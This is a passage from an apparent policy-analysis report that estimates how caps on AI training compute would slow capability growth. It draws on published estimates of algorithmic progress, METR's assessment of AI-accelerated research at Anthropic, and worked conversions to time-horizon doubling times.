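| Saturated test | Yes, but the answer is uninformative | Use a harder test |

Scores are hardest to forecast on a test where every model still performs at chance. Some dangerous capabilities may follow this pattern, appearing only once models cross a threshold. An estimator can forecast the general index instead, but can't convert it into a score on that test until some models have reached the steep part of the test's curve.

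## How fast algorithmic progress stretches a fixed amount of compute

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores far higher on MMLU's exam questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) infers from this comparison that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five a year. The improvement came from better methods and data, which a cap on training compute does not directly limit.

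Effective compute reflects both compute and methods:

effective compute = *A* × *C*

*C* is actual training compute, and *A*, the algorithmic multiplier, is the gain from better methods and data since a reference date.

If *A* grows by a factor of *g* each year, effective compute can still grow by a factor of *g* × *m* a year under a cap. The table shows this growth for several values of *g*, and its last column compares growth in OOMs.

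| Annual growth in *A* | Effective compute under the 0.2 OOM target | Effective compute with fivefold compute growth | Share of growth left under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.4 times a year | 7.5 times a year | 43% |
| 3 times | 4.8 times a year | 15 times a year | 58% |
| 6 times | 9.5 times a year | 30 times a year | 66% |
| 10 times | 16 times a year | 50 times a year | 71% |

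A cap removes a smaller share of progress when methods improve faster. Rules that apply above a fixed compute threshold also weaken over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering such a threshold to catch equally dangerous models. If *A* triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10²³ in five years.

### Estimates from published models

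Researchers estimate *A* indirectly, by working out how much models should have improved from compute alone and attributing the rest of the improvement to methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. The team replaced the parameters and tokens in the Chinchilla formula with "effective" ones, which grow exponentially with the calendar year even if the real numbers stay the same. They fitted about 90 versions to some 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7.5 months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Over 2014 to 2023 that compounds to about 22,000-fold, while physical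 compute grew about a millionfold. The team warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold, and that some methods might help only large models.

The formula assumes that all laboratories use the same methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can bias the result. A laboratory with excellent methods may need less data to beat its rivals, so it trains on less. In the fit, data then appears to have little effect, and too much of the improvement is attributed to the passage of time. The exponent on data is about 0.04 in the 2024 study, compared with about 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla experiments. Taken at face value, this gap means that the estimated logarithmic rate of progress is nine times too high, and correcting it would reduce a threefold annual gain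 to about 13 percent. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two studies differ in many other ways. The bias can also go the other way if the laboratories with the best methods have the most data.

Ho and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their 2025 work on the capability index. They used *k*, the return to compute within the Llama families, to subtract the contribution of compute from each frontier model's score. The remainder, *b*, was the quality of that model's methods.

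Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 index units a year, or about 7 ECI points. The method predicts this much progress a year at constant compute. With *k* = 0.168, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year. The frontier as a whole advanced by 0.55 units a year, and the remaining 0.25 is the gain expected at this *k* from compute growing 4.5-fold a year.

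The multiplier depends heavily on which Llama family supplies *k*, and the gain in index units much less so:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Index gain a year at fixed compute | Annual growth in *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times |

If compute contributed less to a given amount of progress, methods must have contributed more. *k* and the multiplier should therefore come from the same row. Combining the 20-fold multiplier with the average *k* of 0.168 would predict 0.50 index units of progress a year at fixed compute, nearly as much as developers achieved while also increasing compute.

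Whitfill and colleagues applied the same logic to METR's time horizon. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. The horizon scales with effective compute to the power 0.454, so effective compute must have grown by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14-fold a year. If physical compute grew about fourfold a year, methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. The team found the same factor using its own compute data. This figure includes some gains from post-training, but it relies on an exponent estimated from only two model families.

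A larger dataset yields a similar estimate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effect of compute from the effects of methods the whole field shares, each developer's own techniques, and the peculiarities of single models. Shared methods became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of the period. The midpoints of those parts are about 1.6 years apart, so the annual gain is again about 3.5-fold.

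Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, and expect frontier progress to slow if compute growth does. That share partly reflects their sample, in which the top models' compute grew about 5,000-fold in two and a half years. Fivefold annual growth would have produced about a 56-fold increase over that period. If compute grows fivefold and methods improve 3.5-fold, compute accounts for 56 percent of the growth in effective compute.

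### Catching up is faster than moving the frontier

The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each capability level, MIRI tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it so far and fitted a line to how that minimum fell over time. On a weighted average of these lines, the compute needed to reach a given level falls 60-fold a year, halving every two months.

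Such trend lines are often fitted to a few models. Epoch AI gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to about 244 million times in a year.

But catching up may really be faster than moving the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, not the larger one, so the gain looks like it came from better methods.

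A frontier developer under a cap has no larger model to distill from. Distillation would let it reproduce its best model with less compute, but would not by itself make the next one better. The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the best capped models would improve. It is more useful for estimating how soon other developers could match them with much smaller training runs, some below any threshold that regulators monitor.

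*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given quality about threefold a year. This third kind of efficiency is easy to confuse with the other two. The rate happens to match the 2024 estimate for training, but it applies to computation after training, which a training cap doesn't count.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

All these estimates assume that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same fraction at any scale, so a method that halves it for a small training run also halves it for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

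Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the standard language-model design before the Transformer, but the full set of changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Lists of individual innovations can therefore make progress look faster than it was.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers behaved differently. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the scale of a notable model in 2023:

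| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 times |
| Kaplan's split between model size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains grow with the size of the run, and they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the listed gains combined might be only about 20-fold.

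The 2023 figure is an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which might do better with similar effort. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the gap between the LSTM and Transformer scaling exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

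Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose developers increase training compute by a factor of 4.1 each year to build ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but invent no new algorithms. The models become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with scale. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so measured against that baseline the rate of progress is zero.

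These figures imply that the lead grows about 2.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Under the 0.2 OOM target, it would grow by 17 percent a year instead of 63 percent, and at constant compute it would not grow at all. A multiplier measured while compute was rising quickly may therefore include gains that would slow or stop under a cap. Estimates may also count these gains twice, because the returns to compute measured within Transformer families already include the Transformer's advantage at scale.

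Better methods would still work under a cap. If the cap starts from today's largest runs, a new method that suits a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will deliver its full gain at that size. But developers would lose the extra gain from using the method in larger runs, and would get little from methods that help only above the permitted size.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

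effective compute = min(*A*, *C*) × *C*

Suppose *C* is 10, in suitable units. Raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles effective compute from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until *C* grows. Once *A* is larger than *C*, effective compute equals *C*². Effective compute would then grow 2.5-fold a year under the 0.2 OOM target, compared with 25-fold if compute grew fivefold a year, and freezing compute would stop progress.

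Real methods are unlikely to be this dependent on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some changes, such as better normalisation, also work in small runs and can be worth up to 3.5 times the compute, although the most valuable advances did depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a misleading guide, since researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because developers kept making runs larger. A lasting cap would give researchers more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size.

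### How much comes from better data

Patel and Han split the gains another way, between model recipes and datasets. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset that represented the state of the art. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains web pages recommended by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which contains useful pages selected by a trained classifier from a far larger crawl. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Comparing loss would have been unfair because a model is best at predicting text that resembles its training data.

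Over the six years, better data improved models as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

Beren (2025) had already argued, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that better data accounts for most of the gains. As evidence, hepointed to Scale AI and Surge AI, which label data for AI laboratories and each had revenue of around $1 billion. Better data also changes what a model is good at. Beren suspects that the older Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen 3, but no benchmark tests for that. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from training on the kinds of knowledge that benchmarks cover.

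The 12-to-3.7 split may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han note that careful selection of training text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to waste, while a large model can train on mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Many changes to model design were valuable because they kept very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP would hardly show. Both effects suggest that model design matters more, and data selection less, at the scale where a cap would apply.

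*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical forum post, reaches a similar total from a different starting point, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. That cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with nanochat, a recent open project. The post's rough breakdown is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, the quantity a cap limits. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

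The gain from algorithmic progress is smaller when the data is held fixed. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress for a given dataset and model size is a factor of about 1.6 per year. Patel and Han's figure for model recipes alone works out to a factor of about 1.24 per year.

If most algorithmic progress comes from better data, a cap on compute for the final training run alone would not limit that source of progress. A cap on compute for all capabilities research would make developers divide their compute between improving data and larger training runs.

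### What the multipliers leave out

Reinforcement learning is the biggest omission. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, though they cost more to run. Developers publish too little about their RL compute to estimate an annual trend. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress across all stages of training is about tenfold a year, but its wide range includes a doubling.

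Cunningham and colleagues point out that training compute is uncertain for models released since 2024, so recent multipliers depend on guesses about *C* as well as estimates of capability. They would like laboratories to publish the training compute for each new model, along with tests of efficiency at several scales.

Some advances don't fit the formula. Methods that let a model work with much longer documents make new tasks possible, but nobody has a good way to express that as a saving in compute. Other advances save time or money without reducing the number of operations. Suppose a developer buys more chips, but they spend more time waiting for data, so the share of their peak speed it can use falls from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers raise it back to 60. According to the sceptical post, Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of about fourfold annual progress may include gains of this kind,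 which would then be counted twice, once as better methods and once as more compute. Under a cap that counts operations actually performed, such engineering helps a developer finish sooner but doesn't stretch its allowance.

### Choosing a multiplier for a capped forecast

Forecasts published in 2026 still rely heavily on the older numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues also use a threefold gain from algorithms.

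The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions:

| Source | What the estimate measures | Annual growth in *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and model recipes in small runs | 1.9 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of published models | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5 times |
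| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods, judged by MMLU-Pro | 3.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index at the frontier | 6 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, including RL (best guess) | 10 times |
| MIRI | Least compute that reaches a given level | 60 times |

For a cap that covers pretraining and RL together, a multiplier of 3 to 6 is a reasonable starting point if methods keep improving at their recent pace. A value near 2 would make sense if much of the past gain came from scaling up, and one near 10 if RL and better data can keep delivering large gains at a fixed size. The higher value already includes the gains from reasoning models, so adding a separate bonus for them would count those gains twice.

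## Whether a compute cap also slows algorithmic progress

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress, threefold to sixfold a year, come from a period in which developers had more compute for research every year. A forecaster has to decide how much of that progress would continue under a cap. At one extreme, methods keep improving at the old pace, and a cap slows only the growth in training compute. At the other, better methods depend entirely on the compute researchers use to test ideas, so a cap slows algorithmic progress too.

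The first assumption is more plausible for a cap on the largest training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used only 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. Capping those runs would not restrict the experiments and would free some chips for more of them. Developers would mainly lose the gains from methods that work best in larger runs. The second assumption is more plausible for a cap on all research compute, because every experiment would then count toward the cap.

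### Why task length may grow in proportion to research compute

Whitfill and colleagues work out the second assumption mathematically. In their model the time horizon, *Y*, depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, following the power law they fitted to the Llama and Qwen models:

*Y* ∝ (*A* × *C*)^0.454

With all growth measured in OOMs a year, this becomes:

growth in *Y* = 0.454 × (growth in *C* + growth in *A*)

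The next equation comes from the economics of innovation and links *A* to experimental compute, *E*:

improvement in *A* per year ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* sets how much faster improvements arrive when researchers have more compute, and *β* sets how much harder it becomes to find new ones as methods get better. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

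Suppose experimental compute grows steadily. If *E*^*λ* grows faster than *A*^*β*, the fraction rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If it grows more slowly, progress slows down. Progress therefore settles at the rate where the two grow equally fast:

growth in *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth in *E*

The last step assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute. Both then grow as fast as the total:

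growth in *Y* = 0.454 × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth in research compute

The first two factors are constants, so halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the horizon.

One estimate of *λ*/*β* for OpenAI is about 0.95. If compute grows fivefold a year (0.70 OOM), *A* grows 4.6-fold (0.66 OOM), which is within the usual range. The table shows what happens if a cap halves the growth, in OOMs, of one or both kinds of compute.

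| Compute growth that the cap halves | Growth in horizon, OOM a year | Annual multiplier for the horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| Training runs only | 0.46 | 2.9 | 7.9 months |
| Experiments only | 0.47 | 2.9 | 7.7 months |
| Both | 0.31 | 2.0 | 11.7 months |

Even if algorithmic progress depends entirely on experiments, a cap on training runs alone slows capability growth only about half as much as a cap on both training runs and experiments. The slowdown would be smaller if developers used the freed chips for experiments.

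"Halving growth" here means halving the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute added each year, not the annual multiplier. Annual growth falls from 0.70 OOM (fivefold) to 0.35 OOM (2.2-fold). Over three years, compute grows 11-fold instead of 125-fold, and the horizon grows 8.5-fold instead of 72-fold. Capping growth at 2.5-fold a year, half the usual multiplier, leaves 57 percent of the growth in OOMs.

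The full effect also takes time to arrive, because researchers start with methods developed when compute was growing faster. Suppose *λ* is 1, so that twice the experimental compute yields improvements twice as fast. If the growth of experimental compute then falls from fivefold to 2.2-fold, algorithmic progress needs about ten months to get two-thirds of the way to its new rate. A cap would therefore slow algorithmic progress less in its first year than the table suggests.

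### Counting researchers separately

The model treats experimental compute as the only input to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which human researchers, *L*, matter as well:

growth in *A* = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth in *E* + 0.67 × growth in *L*)

The weights again come from an estimate for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because compute was growing much faster than staff and because compute counts twice, in training and in experiments. If a slowdown in investment also reduced hiring, the figure would move back towards 50 percent.

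The result changes more if AI systems do some of the researchers' work. If the combined research workforce of people and AI grows fivefold a year, then by the same formula, halving compute growth would lower the horizon's growth by only about a third.

### The forecast under OpenAI's projected compute

Whitfill and colleagues used the proportional version to forecast the effect of a compute slowdown that OpenAI expected. They estimated OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025 and extended the estimates to 2030 using the company's spending projections, which the press reported in 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep rising at its historical rate. On this path, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

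If the old trend continued, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2029. Under the projected slowdown, it would do so in 2033. The slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by two years, and a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability by seven years.

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later is delayed by one year, and a milestone due four years later is delayed by four. A growth cap would have the same effect, so any estimate of the delay applies only to a particular milestone. If the returns to compute decline as models grow, the delays are even longer. The team also published an online calculator that projects the horizon for any path of compute.

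The forecast is better evidence about delays than about dates. A working month is about 170 hours, and the rough extrapolation from GPT-6 Astra's index score already gives a horizon of 55 hours. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post on METR's updated task set, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If horizon growth strictly tracked compute growth, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to almost 30-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable part of compute spending.

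There is also little direct evidence for the equation that links methods to experiments. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models tests how the horizon responds to training compute, but it can't be used to determine where better methods come from. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without growth in compute. They consider the model accurate only until such a process begins.

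### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the results in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

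Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its internal capability index, have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judges the speed-up to be about two, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

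METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached a pace of about 1.2 without AI. The investigators also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

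Outsiders can't check the central conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would most want for judging a cap. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

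The measurement has other limits. The scores come from well-specified tasks, on which Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve, and METR is unsure how closely the scores track broader ability. One investigator had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the investigator's work.

Later commentators mostly accept the assessment's direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares it with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI rather than compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

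### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

If AI can double the pace of progress while compute grows as before, a cap on compute may slow research less than the proportional model predicts. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. A shortage of experimental compute would weaken the second stage, because researchers would have more ideas than they could test.

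Davidson concludes that the doubling rules out a strong version of the bottleneck view, held by some economists, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. The doubling doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson has always considered more plausible, or show how much progress depends on methods that work only at larger scales. Davidson therefore makes only a minor update about this stage. The update about the first stage is much larger, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in research labour.

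A simple calculation shows why a doubling leaves the later bottleneck open. One candidate for the relation between inputs and progress is a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies to Anthropic:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The table compares this formula with two alternatives, holding research compute fixed. In the first, compute is a strict bottleneck. In the second, the pace is 1/(0.25 + 0.75/labour), so extra labour can at most quadruple it.

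| Research labour, compared with today | Pace with a strict bottleneck | Pace with a ceiling of four | Pace under Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 1 | 3.9 | 12.6 |

A doubling is incompatible with the strict bottleneck, but it fits the ceiling and Greenblatt's formula about equally well. Their predictions differ only once AI has multiplied research labour many times over. At that point, a cap on experimental compute would still hold research back if there is a ceiling, whereas under Greenblatt's formula enough AI labour could outweigh the cap.

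Tadepalli disputes how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. If researcher productivity and experiment compute rose in the same proportion at Anthropic, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55 percent of the combined gain to labour and 45 percent to compute. METR's 80 percent then splits into 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for research compute.

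That split depends on Anthropic having had enough chips to expand its experiments. Additional compute for experiments has to be bought or diverted from training and customers, and if Anthropic couldn't expand it much, AI deserves most of the credit after all. Davidson assumes that only labour accelerated, so the disagreement depends on how fast Anthropic's experimental compute grew before and after October 2025, which Anthropic could publish.

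In Greenblatt's formula, AI has to make research labour 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress when research compute stays fixed. If compute rises in step with labour, doubling productivity is enough. Tadepalli therefore sees the result as an argument for restricting research compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR was judging a company that could keep adding chips, so the finding is weak evidence about a company that couldn't add them.

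Older data don't settle the matter either. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive. They also estimate that for progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or human labour, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, so a 5-point gain would double it. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9 percent per point, or about 54 percent for 5 points, and they think it has been rising.

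If compute were completely frozen, algorithmic progress would gradually fade if the feedback is below the threshold, but could speed up if it is above. METR's later assessment suggests that the feedback may be stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September.

AI systems that do AI research also run on chips. A cap that counts internal use of models, as Dean and Larsen propose, would limit how many of these systems a company can use. It couldn't prevent each system from becoming more capable or needing less compute to run.

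### Modelled effects of cutting research compute

The AI Futures Project has modelled this general kind of rule. Dean and Larsen expect their 15 percent limit to cause a one-year delay. They think that is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

The idea-production equation gives a delay of similar size. In their example, capabilities work drops from 64 to 15 percent of compute, a 4.3-fold cut. If the company's total compute then grows 3.3-fold a year, a rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips, capabilities work has as much compute as before after about 15 months. At first, only training runs are smaller, and the delay is seven or eight months. It approaches 15 months as slower research leaves the company with worse methods than it would otherwise have had. This calculation leaves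 out AI researchers, so the two estimates may agree partly by luck.

Lifland and colleagues examine a stricter rule that would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5 percent for capabilities work. Because safety research can also make models more capable, they add another 5 percent to the effective total. The rule would start once AI fully automates software engineering. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside firms, which could otherwise do the excluded work for them.

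Lifland and colleagues find that such a rule gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, although they would rather have it later, when the risks are higher and AI systems can help more with safety research. If progress accelerates, later stages are shorter, so slowing every stage by the same factor adds less time to the later ones. For example, halving the pace adds twelve months to a twelve-month early stage but only two months to a two-month later stage.

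They also consider letting companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research. In their projections, progress under this rule is faster than under the compute minimums when capability levels are low, and slower when they are high. The rule directly targets the feedback from AI, so it has little effect if that feedback turns out to be weak.

If research compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, a broad growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year would take about two years to remove as much compute as the 15 percent rule removes at once. That timing suits a gradual acceleration, because the cap would be tightest when models are most capable. If AI-driven research accelerated sharply within a year, most of the restriction would come too late.

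## A worked conversion for four growth caps

The calculation below uses a return to compute and a rate of algorithmic progress to convert four growth caps into expected capability growth on the scale of Ho and colleagues. The caps are annual compute multipliers of 1.58 (the 0.2 OOM target), 2, 3 and 4.5. A multiplier of 4.5 is close to the trend over the years their data cover, so it represents the case without a cap. The results assume that the cap binds from the first day and that developers use their whole allowance.

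### Three assumptions about algorithms

In the steady case, methods keep improving at the old pace whatever the cap. Capability then grows each year by:

growth = 0.168 × ln(*m*) + 0.297

The slope of 0.168 is the return to compute within the Llama families, and 0.297 is the yearly gain at fixed compute. Under a cap of 2, compute contributes 0.168 × ln 2 ≈ 0.116 units a year and algorithms contribute 0.297, for a total of about 0.41 units a year.

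With *m* = 4.5, the formula gives 0.55, the same as the observed frontier trend. This match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence for the formula, because Ho and colleagues derived 0.297 from the same frontier scores.

In the proportional case, algorithmic progress slows along with compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The uncapped trend then shrinks in line with the logarithm of the multiplier:

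growth = 0.55 × ln(*m*) / ln(4.5)

A cap of 2 leaves 46 percent of the growth in log compute and therefore 46 percent of capability growth, or 0.25 units a year. Compute contributes 0.116 units, as in the steady case, but algorithms contribute only 0.137, down from 0.297.

The accelerated case, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, assumes that AI systems double the yearly gain from algorithms to 0.594 and that the cap does not slow them.

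| Annual compute multiplier | Steady case | Proportional case | Accelerated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 4.5 (no cap) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

*Growth in index units a year.*

For a strict cap, the assumption about algorithms matters more than the exact multiplier. Tightening the cap from 3 to 1.58 lowers capability growth by 0.11 units a year in the steady case. At 1.58, moving from the steady to the proportional case lowers it by another 0.21.

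The steady case suits a cap on the largest training run, and the proportional case suits a cap on all research compute. Many real caps would fall between the two. A forecaster who thinks half of the algorithmic gain depends on compute growth can average the two cases, which gives 0.33 units a year for a cap of 2.

In the accelerated case, a cap of 2 lowers growth from 0.85 to 0.71 units a year. This reduction of 0.14 is the same as in the steady case, but capped growth is still faster than the uncapped trend of 0.55.

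Doubling the algorithmic term is not an extreme assumption. If the whole frontier sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic, while compute grew as before, the term would have to rise 2.7-fold. It might also keep rising. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research with a fixed stock of compute and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. The outcome depended most on how fast algorithmic efficiency improved. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cap could cause.

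### From index units to task length

In the formula that links the index to METR's time horizon, only the slope of 3.69 affects how fast the horizon grows. If capability grows by *g* units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of *e*^(3.69 × *g*), and its doubling time is:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln(2) / (3.69 × *g*) ≈ 2.25 / *g*

| Annual compute multiplier | Steady case | Proportional case | Accelerated case |
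|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 6.0 months | 13.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 5.5 months | 8.9 months | 3.2 months |
| 3 | 4.7 months | 5.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 4.5 (no cap) | 4.1 months | 4.1 months | 2.7 months |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over two years, the horizon would grow 58-fold without a cap. Under a cap of 2, it would grow 21-fold in the steady case and 6.5-fold in the proportional case.

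The uncapped doubling time of 4.1 months is at the fast end of the four-to-seven-month range Tadepalli gives for the measured trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports slightly faster growth of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

A second check uses the elasticity that Whitfill and colleagues estimated directly from task length. They put algorithmic progress at 1.265 a year in natural logarithms, so the horizon's yearly growth is 0.454 × (ln(*m*) + 1.265). This gives a doubling time of 6.6 months without a cap and 9.4 months with a cap of 2, if the cap doesn't affect algorithmic progress. Both times are longer than those in the table because the estimate reflects the slower trend from 2019 to 2025. But the cap's relative effect is similar, leaving 71 percent of the horizon's growth by this method and 75 percent by the index method.

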